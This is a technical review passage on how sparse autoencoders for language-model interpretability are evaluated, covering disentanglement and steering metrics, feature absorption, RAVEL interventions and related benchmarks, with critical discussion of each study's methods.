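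The grammar probably also raises D, because it expresses tense and voice through verb forms and function words, and domain mostly through nouns. A feature that detects a single word, such as "dragon", would predict the domain but not the tense. Its D would be high because different words express different factors, even if the feature doesn't represent fantasy in general. The grammar doesn't guarantee a high D, though, because some phrases combine factors. For example, "the evil sorcerer" is a subject for sentences that are both negative and fantasy.

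The high D still supports the claim that these autoencoders separate four easily distinguished factors, because features that mixed tense with sentiment throughout would have lowered it.

### Steering one factor at a time

If each feature represents one factor, changing a feature should change only that factor. To test this, Mueller and colleagues chose one feature for each value of a factor, such as past tense or positive sentiment, using two methods. The first picks the feature whose activation correlates most with the label. The second multiplies a feature's activation by the gradient of a probe's output with respect to that activation, which estimates how much the feature contributes to the output.

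They then set the chosen feature to five times its highest activation in the training data, decoded the result and added back the original reconstruction error. Probes on the final layer measured how the probability of each value changed. Let $\Delta_a(b)$ be the change in the log-probability of value $b$ after steering with the feature for value $a$. The scores for value $i$ are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_i(i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta_i(j)|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_i(i)|}{\sum_j |\Delta_j(i)|}$$

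where $j$ runs over the values of all the other factors. Selectivity is high if the feature for past tense changes little besides tense. Independence is high if features for other factors barely affect past tense. Both leave out effects within a factor, because making a sentence more positive has to make it less negative.

Steering usually raised the target value, but it also changed many unrelated ones. The mean scores ranged from 0.21 to 0.62 in the first version of the paper and from 0.23 to 0.84 in the revised one. Some individual values did much better, and the best selectivity in the first version was 2.74, for a sparse shift autoencoder on Pythia-70M. Features chosen by gradient had larger effects than features chosen by correlation but were slightly less selective.

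These scores are ratios and can exceed 1. The four factors have 11 values, so each sum of side effects has seven to nine terms, and a feature that changed every value equally would have a selectivity of about 0.13. A score of 0.25 means the effect on the target is roughly twice the average effect on an unrelated value, and a score of 0.84 means it is nearly seven times as large. The typical feature is more selective than one that changes every value equally, but its side effects add up to more than its intended effect.

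The design may exaggerate the interference in two ways. Five times the highest observed activation is far outside the normal range, and a smaller change might have relatively smaller side effects. The sums also count some side effects more than once, since a shift from active to passive voice changes the probability of both values. Neither point explains why features with high D interfere at all, and neither do the probes, because each one performed at chance on every factor except its own.

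Correlation between factors in the training data made little difference to the overall pattern. Even autoencoders trained on independent factors had unselective features, so the interference does not come mainly from these correlations.

### Additive effects without selectivity

Mueller and colleagues also steered with two features at once and compared the result with the sum of the features' separate effects. The two matched closely, with an $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00 in the paper's first version and between 0.98 and 1.00 in the revised one.

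Effects can be additive and still unselective. Suppose that steering changes the log-odds of two values as follows:

| Steering | Science | Past tense |
|---|---|---|
| Science feature alone | +3 | +1 |
| Past-tense feature alone | +0.5 | +2 |
| Both features | +3.5 | +3 |

The last row is exactly the sum of the others, so $R^2$ is 1. The effects are additive because neither feature alters the effect of the other. But the features aren't selective, because each affects both values, and a selective feature would have no effect on other factors.

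The paper treats additivity as evidence that the features act on separate subspaces, which it calls disjointness, but the test does not establish this. Steering adds a multiple of a decoder direction to the residual stream. If the final probe responds linearly to such additions, the effects of any two features will add up, even if their decoder directions are identical. The experiment shows that the response was close to linear. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries the added vector directly to the final layer, where the probe can detect it.

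Additivity is still useful. If the effects also scale with steering strength, a researcher could measure the side effects once and cancel them. In the example, combining the science feature at full strength with the past-tense feature at minus half strength would raise science by 2.75 and leave tense unchanged. But the researcher would then be controlling one factor with a combination of features, which a one-to-one match between features and factors was supposed to make unnecessary.

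### First letters and feature absorption

The generated sentences show that factors are spread over many features, but not how the spreading works. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) traced this in detail, using the first letter of a token as the known factor. These labels are exact, and the researchers could check that the model uses the information by prompting it to name the letter. They gave the model a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the residual stream at that word. Most of the experiments used Gemma-2-2B and public autoencoders with about 16,000 or 65,000 features.

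A probe was trained for each letter and paired with the feature whose encoder direction was most similar to it. The probes had higher F1 scores than the features of every autoencoder. As on SynthSAEBench, features from autoencoders with a higher L0 had higher recall and lower precision.

One feature in layer 3 appeared to detect words that start with S, with an F1 of 0.81. It fired on most such words, but not on "short", where a feature that responds to variants of "short" fired instead. The second feature's decoder direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the first feature's. But it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction to the residual stream.

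To test whether the model relied on that contribution, the researchers set features to zero one at a time. Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other feature. If they first subtracted the probe direction from the "short" feature, removing the rest had no significant effect. The "short" feature was therefore supplying the first letter, as the main feature does for most other S words. The researchers call this "feature absorption".

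#### Why training favours absorption

Absorption saves activations when one factor implies another, as in Dorrell's example of digits in base64 text. Let $g_1$ be the direction of "starts with S" and $g_2$ the direction of "short", at right angles and each with length 1. Whenever "short" is present, so is "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues consider a pair of features with these encoder directions $e$ and decoder directions $d$:

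$$e_1 = g_1 - \delta g_2, \quad d_1 = g_1, \qquad e_2 = g_2, \quad d_2 = g_2 + \delta g_1$$

At $\delta = 0$ each feature stands for one factor. At $\delta = 1$ absorption is complete. On a word that starts with S but is not "short", only feature 1 fires, at strength 1. On "short", feature 1 fires at $1-\delta$ and feature 2 at 1. The reconstruction is

$$(1-\delta)\,g_1 + (g_2 + \delta g_1) = g_1 + g_2$$

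so it is perfect for every $\delta$. The average L1 penalty, before weighting by $\lambda$, is

$$p_{10} + (2-\delta)\,p_{11}$$

where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both factors are present and $p_{10}$ the probability that only the general one is. More absorption always lowers it. With $p_{10} = 0.20$ and $p_{11} = 0.05$, the penalty falls from 0.30 to 0.25.

In the proof, the decoder direction of feature 2 grows longer as $\delta$ rises. Many autoencoders fix this length at 1, so feature 2 must fire more strongly instead. The penalty at full absorption in the example is then 0.27, which is still below 0.30, so the conclusion holds.

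Trained autoencoders behaved as the proof predicts. In a simulation with four perpendicular factors and four features, the autoencoder learned every factor correctly when all were independent, but absorption appeared when one factor could occur only with another. Absorption, unlike feature hedging, can therefore occur even when the dictionary has room for every factor. A BatchTopK autoencoder, which has no L1 penalty, also showed absorption, because merging the factors frees one of its limited number of active features for other uses.

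Absorption can also be partial. In another simulation, the strength of the general factor varied from sample to sample:

| Strength of general factor | Strength of specific factor | Activation of general feature | Activation of specific feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

The specific feature carries a fixed amount of the general factor, and the general feature supplies the rest. The general feature's activation of 0.22 therefore greatly understates a factor that is present at full strength. Absorption was weaker but still appeared when the specific factor occurred without the general one 5% of the time.

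#### Measuring absorption

To measure how common absorption is, the researchers had to separate it from ordinary feature splitting. In one autoencoder, one feature fired on words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another on words beginning with a capital "L". Such a split is easy to understand and does not leave arbitrary gaps. The procedure therefore has four steps:

1. Train k-sparse probes for a letter, and count an extra feature as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03.
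2. Find words that the ordinary probe classifies correctly but on which none of the split features fires.
3. Estimate how much each active feature contributes to the model's answer on these words.
4. Count a case as absorption if the feature with the largest contribution has a cosine above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next feature by at least 1.0 in its effect on the model's output score for the correct letter.

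The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words that the probe classifies correctly. Chanin and colleagues plot the rates without stating an average. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including ones they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Rates were higher in autoencoders that were sparser or had larger dictionaries, and varied widely between letters.

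The true extent of absorption is probably greater, because the procedure ignores partial absorption and cases in which several features share the role of the missing one. The procedure also works only up to layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B. By about layer 18, the model has copied the letter to the position where it will give its answer, so changing features at the original word has little effect.

Absorption does not always lower D. If the list of factors contains only the 26 letters, the "short" feature predicts only S, so it counts as perfectly disentangled. Absorption lowers completeness (C) instead, because a predictor for S needs the main feature plus a feature for each exception. Similar absorption may explain the low C on generated sentences, where features for individual words could have absorbed parts of domain or sentiment. The DCI scores do not show whether this is absorption or a clean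 split.

#### Later work on absorption

Separate encoder and decoder weights make absorption possible. In the equations above, the encoder of feature 1 subtracts "short" while its decoder points exactly along "starts with S". If both had to use the same direction, the subtraction would also appear in the decoder and damage the reconstruction. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* reports that tying the weights in this way removed absorption in small simulations. Those simulations do not show how much tied weights would harm an SAE trained on a language model, where the encoder also has to filter out interference between thousands of overlapping directions.

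Matryoshka autoencoders also reduce absorption, but they increase hedging. *Tree SAE* (2026), which proposes an autoencoder for hierarchical features, still uses the first-letter test to measure absorption and splitting. It counts a feature as representing a letter only if its F1 is above 0.4. This threshold is lenient, because a feature can meet it while missing many words that start with the letter.

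### Models trained on formal languages

Mueller and colleagues' grammar determines the labels, but Pythia and Gemma learned from other text and may not use the same categories. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, reduced this uncertainty by training small transformers from scratch on three artificial languages. The models had two blocks and a 128-dimensional residual stream, and more than 99% of the strings they generated were valid.

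One language, Dyck-2, consists of correctly matched brackets of two types. Another, Expr, consists of arithmetic expressions in which the operator comes before its operands. The third is a fragment of English with six parts of speech. To generate valid strings, a model has to keep track of certain quantities. In Expr, for example, the number of expressions still needed starts at 1. An operator with $n$ operands adds $n-1$, a digit subtracts 1, and the string is complete when the number reaches 0. A model could use an equivalent calculation, but it would still need this information.

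The researchers trained autoencoders with 128 to 1,024 features on the output of the first block and inspected the features by hand. Several matched the expected factors closely:

| Language | Factor | Correlation with feature |
|---|---|---|
| Expr | exactly one more expression needed | 0.972 |
| English | adverb | 0.999 |
| English | adjective | 0.985 |
| English | verb | 0.964 |
| English | conjunction | 0.932 |
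| Dyck-2 | bracket depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |
| Dyck-2 | no open brackets of one type | 0.814 |

These results are the successes from a search across many autoencoders, so they show that good features can arise but don't show how often. Each is a correlation for an individual factor, not D or an average over a fixed list.

Reconstruction quality depended heavily on the training setup. Menon and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' reconstructions and measured the percentage of the model's strings that were still valid. For TopK autoencoders on Expr, the average was 99.88% without normalisation and 0% when both the inputs and the reconstructions were normalised. On English, the same change reduced the average from 92.46% to 0.37%. Most averages for autoencoders with an L1 penalty were close to zero. Menon and colleagues state that L1 training consistently failed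 to produce interpretable features, but their list of successes includes a feature from an L1 autoencoder that detects the last token of an Expr string with a correlation of 0.984.

#### Features that detect a factor without controlling it

The researchers then fixed a feature's activation at values from minus its observed maximum to plus that maximum. If the model used the Expr counter feature, a high value should have made it stop after one more expression. In four published examples, the inputs needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions, and the model produced exactly that many whether the feature was at its minimum, zero or its maximum. In the English model, changing the adjective feature had essentially no effect on the parts of speech the model produced or how often its sentences were grammatical.

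A feature can correlate with a factor at 0.97 or 0.985 and still have no visible influence on the output. The second block received only the reconstruction, so all the information it used had passed through the autoencoder's features. If the model still counted correctly with the counter feature set to zero, other features must have carried the count. This is another case of low completeness, and it means that changing the counter feature alone is not enough to control the model's counting.

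Redundancy is especially likely in the English experiment. The autoencoder with the adjective feature had 1,024 features, and up to 128 could be active at once, which is also the dimension of the residual stream. This code is hardly sparse, so information about adjectives could easily appear in many features. In the Expr autoencoder, only 16 of the 256 features could be active at once, so its result is more informative.

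Menon and colleagues tried to correct the problem by adding a term to the loss. For two tokens from the same string with codes $z_1$ and $z_2$, it penalises

$$\bigl\lVert\, g(\lambda z_1 + (1-\lambda) z_2) - \bigl(\lambda g(z_1) + (1-\lambda) g(z_2)\bigr) \bigr\rVert^2$$

where $g(z)$ is the model's output when it continues from code $z$, and $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A blend of two codes should then produce the same blend of outputs. With this term, raising the adjective feature made nouns more likely to follow, as the grammar requires. But the share of grammatical sentences dropped sharply as soon as the mix of parts of speech changed noticeably.

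The method found features only for adjectives, verbs and adverbs. What may follow these words does not depend on the rest of the sentence, whereas what may follow a noun depends on whether the noun is a subject or an object. The researchers attribute this result to the new term rewarding a linear response, which is easier to achieve when the model does not need attention (the mechanism that combines information from different tokens). The method found nothing in Dyck-2 or Expr, which both depend on counting. It therefore makes some features effective but in doing so misses factors that the model uses in a less linear way.

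### Words with several meanings

*Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* (Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues, 2025) uses word meaning as the known factor. Its test, PS-Eval, has 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word. The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the other half. For example, one pair uses "space" in a sentence about astronauts and in one about a gap between teeth. The shared word is always a single token in GPT-2 small, so both sentences contain the same token and only the context distinguishes the meanings.

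The test compares the most strongly active feature at the word in each sentence. Ideally, this top feature is the same when the word's meaning is the same and different when the meaning differs. Recall is the share of same-meaning pairs with the same top feature, and specificity is the share of different-meaning pairs with different top features. Precision is the share of pairs with the same top feature that also have the same meaning. Unlike D, these scores don't require a predictor, and they don't measure whether a feature also responds to other words.

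By default, the autoencoders had 32 features per coordinate (24,576 in total) and used layer 4. The ReLU autoencoder had the highest F1, followed by JumpReLU and then TopK, even though JumpReLU and TopK are designed to give better reconstruction at a given sparsity. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity does not necessarily produce better features. Accuracy rose with dictionary size up to about 64 features per coordinate. Specificity increased from about layer 6 onwards, even as reconstruction got worse.

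The conclusion is plausible, but F1 is an unsafe basis for the ranking. Two useless autoencoders would get these scores:

| Top feature | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always the same for a given word | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| different for every sentence | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

An autoencoder that represents only the word and not its meaning gets an F1 of 0.67, so a higher F1 can reflect a stronger tendency to represent the word itself. The researchers warn that specificity can mislead in the opposite way, because an autoencoder with random activations reached the highest possible value. Accuracy gives both failures equal weight and is the safer summary. The same ambiguity affects their comparison of model components, in which attention output features had higher specificity but lower F1 than residual stream features.

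Comparing only the top feature in each sentence is another weakness. The "short" feature in the first-letter study fired about five times as strongly as the feature for S. If features for particular words are often this strong, the top feature will frequently be the same in both sentences, even when weaker features distinguish the meanings. Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that the top feature may reflect something unrelated to meaning. Their examples are mixed. For "space", the top features promoted words such as "shuttle" and "gravity" in one sentence and "Layout" and "occupied" in the other. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the most promoted token was "oons", as in "balloons".

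They also report that the codes for two meanings of a word were further apart than the original activations were. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because sparse codes with few shared features tend to be far apart for any two inputs. The relevant test is whether codes for different meanings are further apart than codes for repeated uses of the same meaning.

### Where the results agree and conflict

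The studies of generated sentences, first letters and formal languages all found features that detect a known factor well, but the best such feature is rarely the model's whole representation of the factor. Tense and domain each take about ten features, a feature for the first letter S misses some words that start with S, and a model can keep counting without its counter feature. High correlation and high D can therefore occur together with low C.

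The results of the interventions appear to conflict. Menon and colleagues saw no effect, Mueller and colleagues saw too many effects, and Chanin and colleagues had partial success. Chanin and colleagues tried to change the first letter that the model named by setting the feature for the correct letter to zero and giving the feature for another letter its usual activation. In layers 7 to 9, interventions with the best autoencoders often made the model switch letters, but its answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others.

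| Study | How researchers chose the feature | New activation | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon and colleagues | correlation with the factor | between minus and plus its maximum | generated strings |
| Chanin and colleagues | similarity to a probe | zero for the old letter, average for the new one | probability of each letter |
| Mueller and colleagues | correlation or gradient | five times its maximum | probes on the final layer |

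The strength of the intervention probably explains part of the difference. At normal strengths, other features that carry the same factor can outweigh the change, which would explain both the failures on formal languages and the words whose first letter did not switch. At five times the maximum, the feature overwhelms the others, but any component of its direction that affects another factor grows in proportion. Probes can also detect changes too small to alter the generated text. No experiment varied all of these conditions, so this explanation is untested.

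Results for TopK also differ between studies, whose settings were very different. TopK did well on generated sentences and usually reconstructed formal languages better than L1 training, but it came last on words with several meanings. In that last test, Minegishi and colleagues allowed 96 to 384 active features for a residual stream of 768 coordinates, which is far from the sparse setting TopK is intended for, and their F1 metric gives higher scores to features that ignore meaning. On generated sentences, the ReLU autoencoders that TopK outperformed had around half of their features active. Neither comparison held L0 equal across designs, so neither shows which activation function produces features that track factors best.

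The choice of factors determines which failures a test can reveal. Voice, tense, sentiment and domain do not imply one another, so none of them can absorb another. A word always implies its first letter, which makes absorption easy to find. Natural language contains many such hierarchies (court judgments are legal text, and dogs are animals), and a test restricted to independent factors will miss the errors they cause.

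## Experiments that change features and watch the model's output

A feature can predict a factor even if the model gets that factor from somewhere else. For example, the model of arithmetic expressions kept counting without its counter feature. To find out whether a model relies on a feature, a researcher has to change the feature and see whether the model's output changes.

The change should also leave the model's answers about other factors as they were. If an intervention makes the model place Paris in Japan but also give its language as Japanese and its continent as Asia, the researcher may have replaced Paris with Tokyo.

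### RAVEL step by step

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a dataset, *RAVEL*, for testing this. It covers five types of entity, including cities, verbs and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. For the 3,552 cities, these are country, continent, language, latitude, longitude and time zone. The researchers generally keep only prompts that the model answers correctly, so that they can attribute a changed answer to the intervention.

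To test whether a chosen set of features represents a city's country, a researcher would take these steps:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city", encode the residual stream at "Tokyo" and record the activations of the chosen features.
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the country of" and encode the residual stream at "Paris".
3. Give the chosen features their Tokyo activations, leave all other features alone, decode the result and put it back into the residual stream.
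4. Check whether the model now answers "Japan".
5. Repeat the swap with prompts about the continent and language of Paris, where the answers should still be "Europe" and "French".

Huang and colleagues call this swap an interchange intervention. It gives each feature a value that occurs on real text, unlike steering at five times the highest activation.

The cause score is the share of swaps after which the target attribute has the new city's value. The isolation score is the share of swaps after which another attribute keeps its old value, averaged over the other attributes. The combined score is

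$$\text{RAVEL disentanglement} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{cause} + \text{isolation})$$

If the country changes in 80% of swaps, while the continent stays the same in 90% and the language in 60%, then the cause score is 0.80, the isolation score is 0.75 and the combined score is 0.775.

Even trivial interventions can reach a combined score of about 0.5. Changing nothing gives perfect isolation and a cause score of about 0, and replacing the whole vector can give the opposite result. Both interventions score above 0.5 when many pairs of cities share a value, such as their continent.

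On Llama2-7B, Huang and colleagues' sparse autoencoder scored 48.6% on entities held out from training and 46.8% on held-out prompts, about the same as changing nothing. The best supervised method scored 60.1% and 65.6% on the same two tests. The result is weak evidence about newer designs, because Huang and colleagues used an early ReLU autoencoder and chose its features with a linear classifier instead of testing which ones affected the output.

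Even the supervised methods failed to separate country from language, or latitude from longitude, so the Paris example is one of the harder cases. Poor isolation can also come from the model rather than the features. A country determines its continent, so if later layers compute the continent from the country, changing the country should change both answers.

### Country and continent in GPT-2 small

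In *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) applied the test to four public autoencoders. They used 40 cities whose names are single tokens and whose country and continent the model knew. They chose which features to swap by training a mask, a set of on-off switches for the features, on the results of the swaps.

They compared the autoencoders with the single coordinates of the residual stream, which they call neurons, and with distributed alignment search. This supervised method learns a rotation of the stream that puts the target attribute into its own coordinates. These are the percentages for layer 1:

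| Method | Country changed | Continent kept | Combined | Continent changed | Country kept | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distributed alignment search | 94 | 93 | 94 | 94 | 99 | 96 |
| Stream coordinates | 96 | 46 | 71 | 48 | 97 | 72 |
| OpenAI, TopK | 95 | 51 | 73 | 49 | 97 | 73 |
| Apollo, end-to-end with later layers | 86 | 33 | 59 | 32 | 82 | 57 |
| Apollo, end-to-end | 84 | 24 | 54 | 24 | 81 | 52 |
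| Bloom, ReLU | 49 | 36 | 43 | 37 | 52 | 45 |

The supervised method shows that country and continent are separable in this model. Only the TopK autoencoder matched the stream coordinates, though it fell slightly behind them at layer 5.

The scores of about 72 may not reflect any separation. For the stream coordinates, the mask swapped 89% of coordinates to change the country but only 12% to change the continent. If nearly half of the city pairs share a continent, swapping everything would change the country almost every time and leave the continent right in nearly half of the cases. Swapping nothing would keep the country almost every time and give the target continent in nearly half of the cases. Both patterns closely match the table for the coordinates and for the TopK autoencoder.

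Poor reconstruction also lowers the scores. At layer 1, when Chaudhary and Geiger inserted reconstructions without any swap, the model kept 95% of its correct answers with the TopK autoencoder but only about half with Bloom's. It kept 1% or less with the Apollo autoencoder trained to preserve later layers as well as the output. That is hard to reconcile with this autoencoder's 86% success rate in changing the country, so its row deserves little weight.

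### RAVEL on newer autoencoders

Karvonen and colleagues included RAVEL in *SAEBench*, using cities and Nobel laureates as entities, with three attributes for each. They worked at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B and trained the mask on 7,000 examples, half rewarding a change in the target attribute and half rewarding stability in the others. A supervised rotation trained in the same way scored 0.87, which is a practical ceiling.

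Among autoencoders with about 65,000 features and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka scored highest and ReLU lowest. Matryoshka reconstructed less accurately than TopK and BatchTopK, so accurate reconstruction was not enough to predict selective control.

Scores also rose with L0 and were highest at L0 values above 400, beyond the usual range. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that an autoencoder with few active features has to combine several factors in each one. Another possible reason is that the mask can select from more features when more are active. The supervised rotation, which is not sparse, scores higher still.

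The mask can select a very large number of features. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, ran the *SAEBench* procedure for the country of a city on three autoencoders with 65,536 features each:

| Autoencoder | Features selected for country | Selected features with a measurable effect in at least eight contexts |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,828 | 1,167 |
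| Matryoshka | 3,654 | 1,750 |
| ReLU | 12,900 | 7,715 |

Many of the selected features rarely fire on these prompts, so the counts in the left column are higher than the number the intervention needs. But even the counts in the right column are far from one feature per factor. A high RAVEL score shows that some group of features encodes the country separately from the other attributes. Completeness can still be very low, because the score does not depend on the size of the group.

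### Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation

*SAEBench* has two further tests that set a limited number of features to zero. Karvonen and colleagues chose zeroing because amplifying or swapping a few features can change an answer even when many other features represent the same factor. Zeroing removes the factor completely only if the researcher has found all the features that represent it.

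Both tests measure the result with probes, which classify the altered activations directly, without running the language model's remaining layers. This makes the tests fast, but they show only what information remains in the vector, not whether the model's output would change.

Spurious correlation removal starts with a probe that has learned the wrong thing. In the example that Karvonen and colleagues give, the training texts are biographies of male professors and female nurses, so a probe for profession also learns to rely on gender. The researchers then

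1. train another probe to predict gender and find the features that contribute most to its output, usually 20;
2. set those features to zero;
3. test the original profession probe on a balanced set that also includes female professors and male nurses.

If $A_{\text{base}}$ is the biased probe's accuracy before the change, $A_{\text{abl}}$ its accuracy afterwards and $A_{\text{oracle}}$ the accuracy of a probe trained on unbiased labels, the score is

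$$S_{\text{SCR}} = \frac{A_{\text{abl}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

If removing the features raises accuracy from 0.65 to 0.80, and the best possible accuracy is 0.95, the score is 0.5 because removal achieves half of the possible improvement. A high score should mean that a few features hold most of the information about gender and little about profession. A low score could mean either that much of the gender information lies outside the 20 features or that removing them also damages the information about profession.

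Targeted probe perturbation needs no biased dataset. The researchers train one probe for each of several classes, such as accountant, architect, attorney, dentist and filmmaker. They zero the features most relevant to one class and observe the accuracy of every probe. Let $A_j$ be the original accuracy of the probe for class $j$, and $A_{i,j}$ its accuracy without the features for class $i$. The score is the average loss of accuracy on the targeted class minus the average loss on the others:

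$$S_{\text{TPP}} = \operatorname*{mean}_{i=j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j}) - \operatorname*{mean}_{i\neq j}\,(A_j - A_{i,j})$$

If removing each class's features lowers the accuracy of its own probe from 0.95 to 0.70 and that of the others from 0.95 to 0.93, the score is 0.25 − 0.02 = 0.23. (Karvonen and colleagues print the differences the other way round, which would make good autoencoders score below zero, but they treat high scores as good.)

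A high score should mean that a small group of features holds most of the information about each class and that different classes use different groups. The test can't detect every kind of mixing. Each text belongs to exactly one class, so the score shows whether features for dentists are separate from features for attorneys. Features for dentists could also hold information about gender without lowering the score.

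At the usual L0 values, Matryoshka autoencoders did best on both targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal in Gemma-2-2B. Targeted probe perturbation scores, like RAVEL scores, were best at L0 values above 400. Spurious correlation removal scores were not, even though both tests zero a fixed number of features and measure the effect with probes.

### Supervised dictionaries as a yardstick

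RAVEL uses attributes that people find natural, but the model may organise its knowledge differently. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2024) uses a task for which earlier research had worked out much of the model's method. GPT-2 small receives a sentence that first mentions both Mary and John and then breaks off after "John gave a book to". It has to supply the indirect object, "Mary".

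Three properties determine how the model processes such a sentence: the name of the indirect object, the name of the subject and the order in which the two names first appear. For each value of each property, Makelov and colleagues calculated a vector from the labels. The vector for "the indirect object is Mary" is the average activation over sentences in which this is true, minus the average over all sentences:

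$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO}=\text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

The reconstruction of an activation $a$ is the overall average plus one vector for each of the three properties. This is a supervised feature dictionary, with one feature per value and three active at a time. To change the indirect object from Mary to another name, the researcher subtracts Mary's vector and adds the new name's vector. In the 2024 version, more than 80% of these edits led to the same next word as inserting the activation from a real sentence with the new value.

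The researchers then trained sparse autoencoders on the same activations, which come from attention heads, not the residual stream. They compared them with the supervised dictionary in three ways:

- For reconstruction, they replaced the activations with reconstructions and measured how strongly the model still preferred the right name. They also removed the reconstruction and kept only the remaining error, to check that the model could no longer do the task.
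- For control, they let an algorithm remove a few active features and add a few others, so as to bring the activation as close as possible to that of the sentence with the new value.
- For interpretability, they looked for features that fire on sentences with a particular name, order or combination of these, and scored the match with F1.

The control test does not require one feature per name, because the algorithm can choose different features for every sentence. An autoencoder with a separate feature for every combination of names and order could therefore make any edit by replacing the whole activation. To check for this, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

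The results changed between versions of the paper. In the 2024 version, editing features from autoencoders trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the indirect object, but it took more features than with the supervised dictionary. With autoencoders trained on ordinary web text, edits often required changing 32 or more features, and controlled the model no better than edits using task-specific autoencoders with random decoder directions. The published version, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), added TopK autoencoders and gated autoencoders, which compute separately whether a feature fires and how strongly. Swapping one feature for another now worked about as well as the supervised edits, especially with TopK.

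This is good evidence that an autoencoder can find useful units without labels, but the conditions were favourable. The successful autoencoders were trained only on sentences from the task, and the researchers set TopK to three active features to match the three known properties, which nobody can do for ordinary text.

Makelov and colleagues also found that training can miss a factor that matters to the model. In one attention head, removing the vectors for the subject's name affected the model's preference about as much as removing those for the indirect object's name. Yet across a wide range of settings, autoencoders learned many features for indirect objects there but few for subjects. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer, and when the researchers shrank them, the autoencoders learned more features for subjects. An autoencoder can therefore miss an important factor if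 its vectors are short.

### Detecting a factor and producing it

In the task with two names, features that detected a name were often fairly good at changing it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, tested whether this holds in general. They sampled 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B and gave each feature two scores. Both scores use the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction would promote most if it acted directly on the output.

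The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raise the feature by ten times the strongest activation present. They measure how much this increases the rank-weighted probability of the top token on the list.

Few features had both a high input score and a high output score. One feature fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately did not change the topic of the model's text, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if continuing from "primary". Another feature had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it made the model write fluent sentences about hair. Features like the first were mostly in early layers, and features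 like the second were mostly in late layers.

Arad and colleagues then discarded features with low output scores and tested the rest on AxBench, a benchmark for steering:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder, previously published | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Sparse autoencoder, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Sparse autoencoder, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
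| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement, but this is relative to the published scores. Compared with the paper's own rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31. AxBench pairs each concept with a feature in advance, so discarding a feature seems to drop its concept from the average instead of finding a better feature for it. The output score helps predict which features will steer well, but the comparison does not show that filtering makes more concepts steerable.

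The output score also works only for features that promote recognisable tokens. A feature that made the model write in the passive voice could score low because no short list of words defines that voice.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several steering methods and tasks, that the features most correlated with a behaviour were not the best ones for producing it. Features whose directions resembled that of a probe for the behaviour tended to steer about as well as one another, which suggests that feature splitting had spread the behaviour over several features.

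#### Features whose effect depends on the context

Hoang and colleagues tested whether a feature has the same effect in every context. They removed one active feature from the reconstruction in up to 64 contexts and recorded how the model's scores for all possible next tokens changed. If the feature's effect is consistent, these changes should point in the same direction.

One study compared features for concepts with features for functions, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt or applying a rule that the prompt defines. The researchers used the RAVEL mask for country to select the concept features. For the function features, they chose those that fired on at least 90% of a task's examples, whatever the particular words were.

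The function features clearly affected the model's output. In one task, the prompt assigned arbitrary labels to words and the model had to give the right label. Zeroing nine function features of a TopK autoencoder reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while zeroing nine random features with similar activations left it at 93.6% on average. However, only three of the 239 function features selected across tasks and autoencoders had effects with a consistent direction. This makes sense for copying, because a copying feature has to make "apple" more likely in one prompt and "car" more likely in another.

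Consistent directions were also rare among concept features. They occurred in 14 of 1,167 features for TopK, 6 of 1,750 for Matryoshka and 5 of 7,715 for ReLU. A larger share, 14% to 36% depending on the autoencoder, had effects confined to a few directions or showed some other simple structure. The mask may have selected many features that contribute little to the country, so these shares probably understate how regular the important features are.

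#### What this means for the disentanglement score

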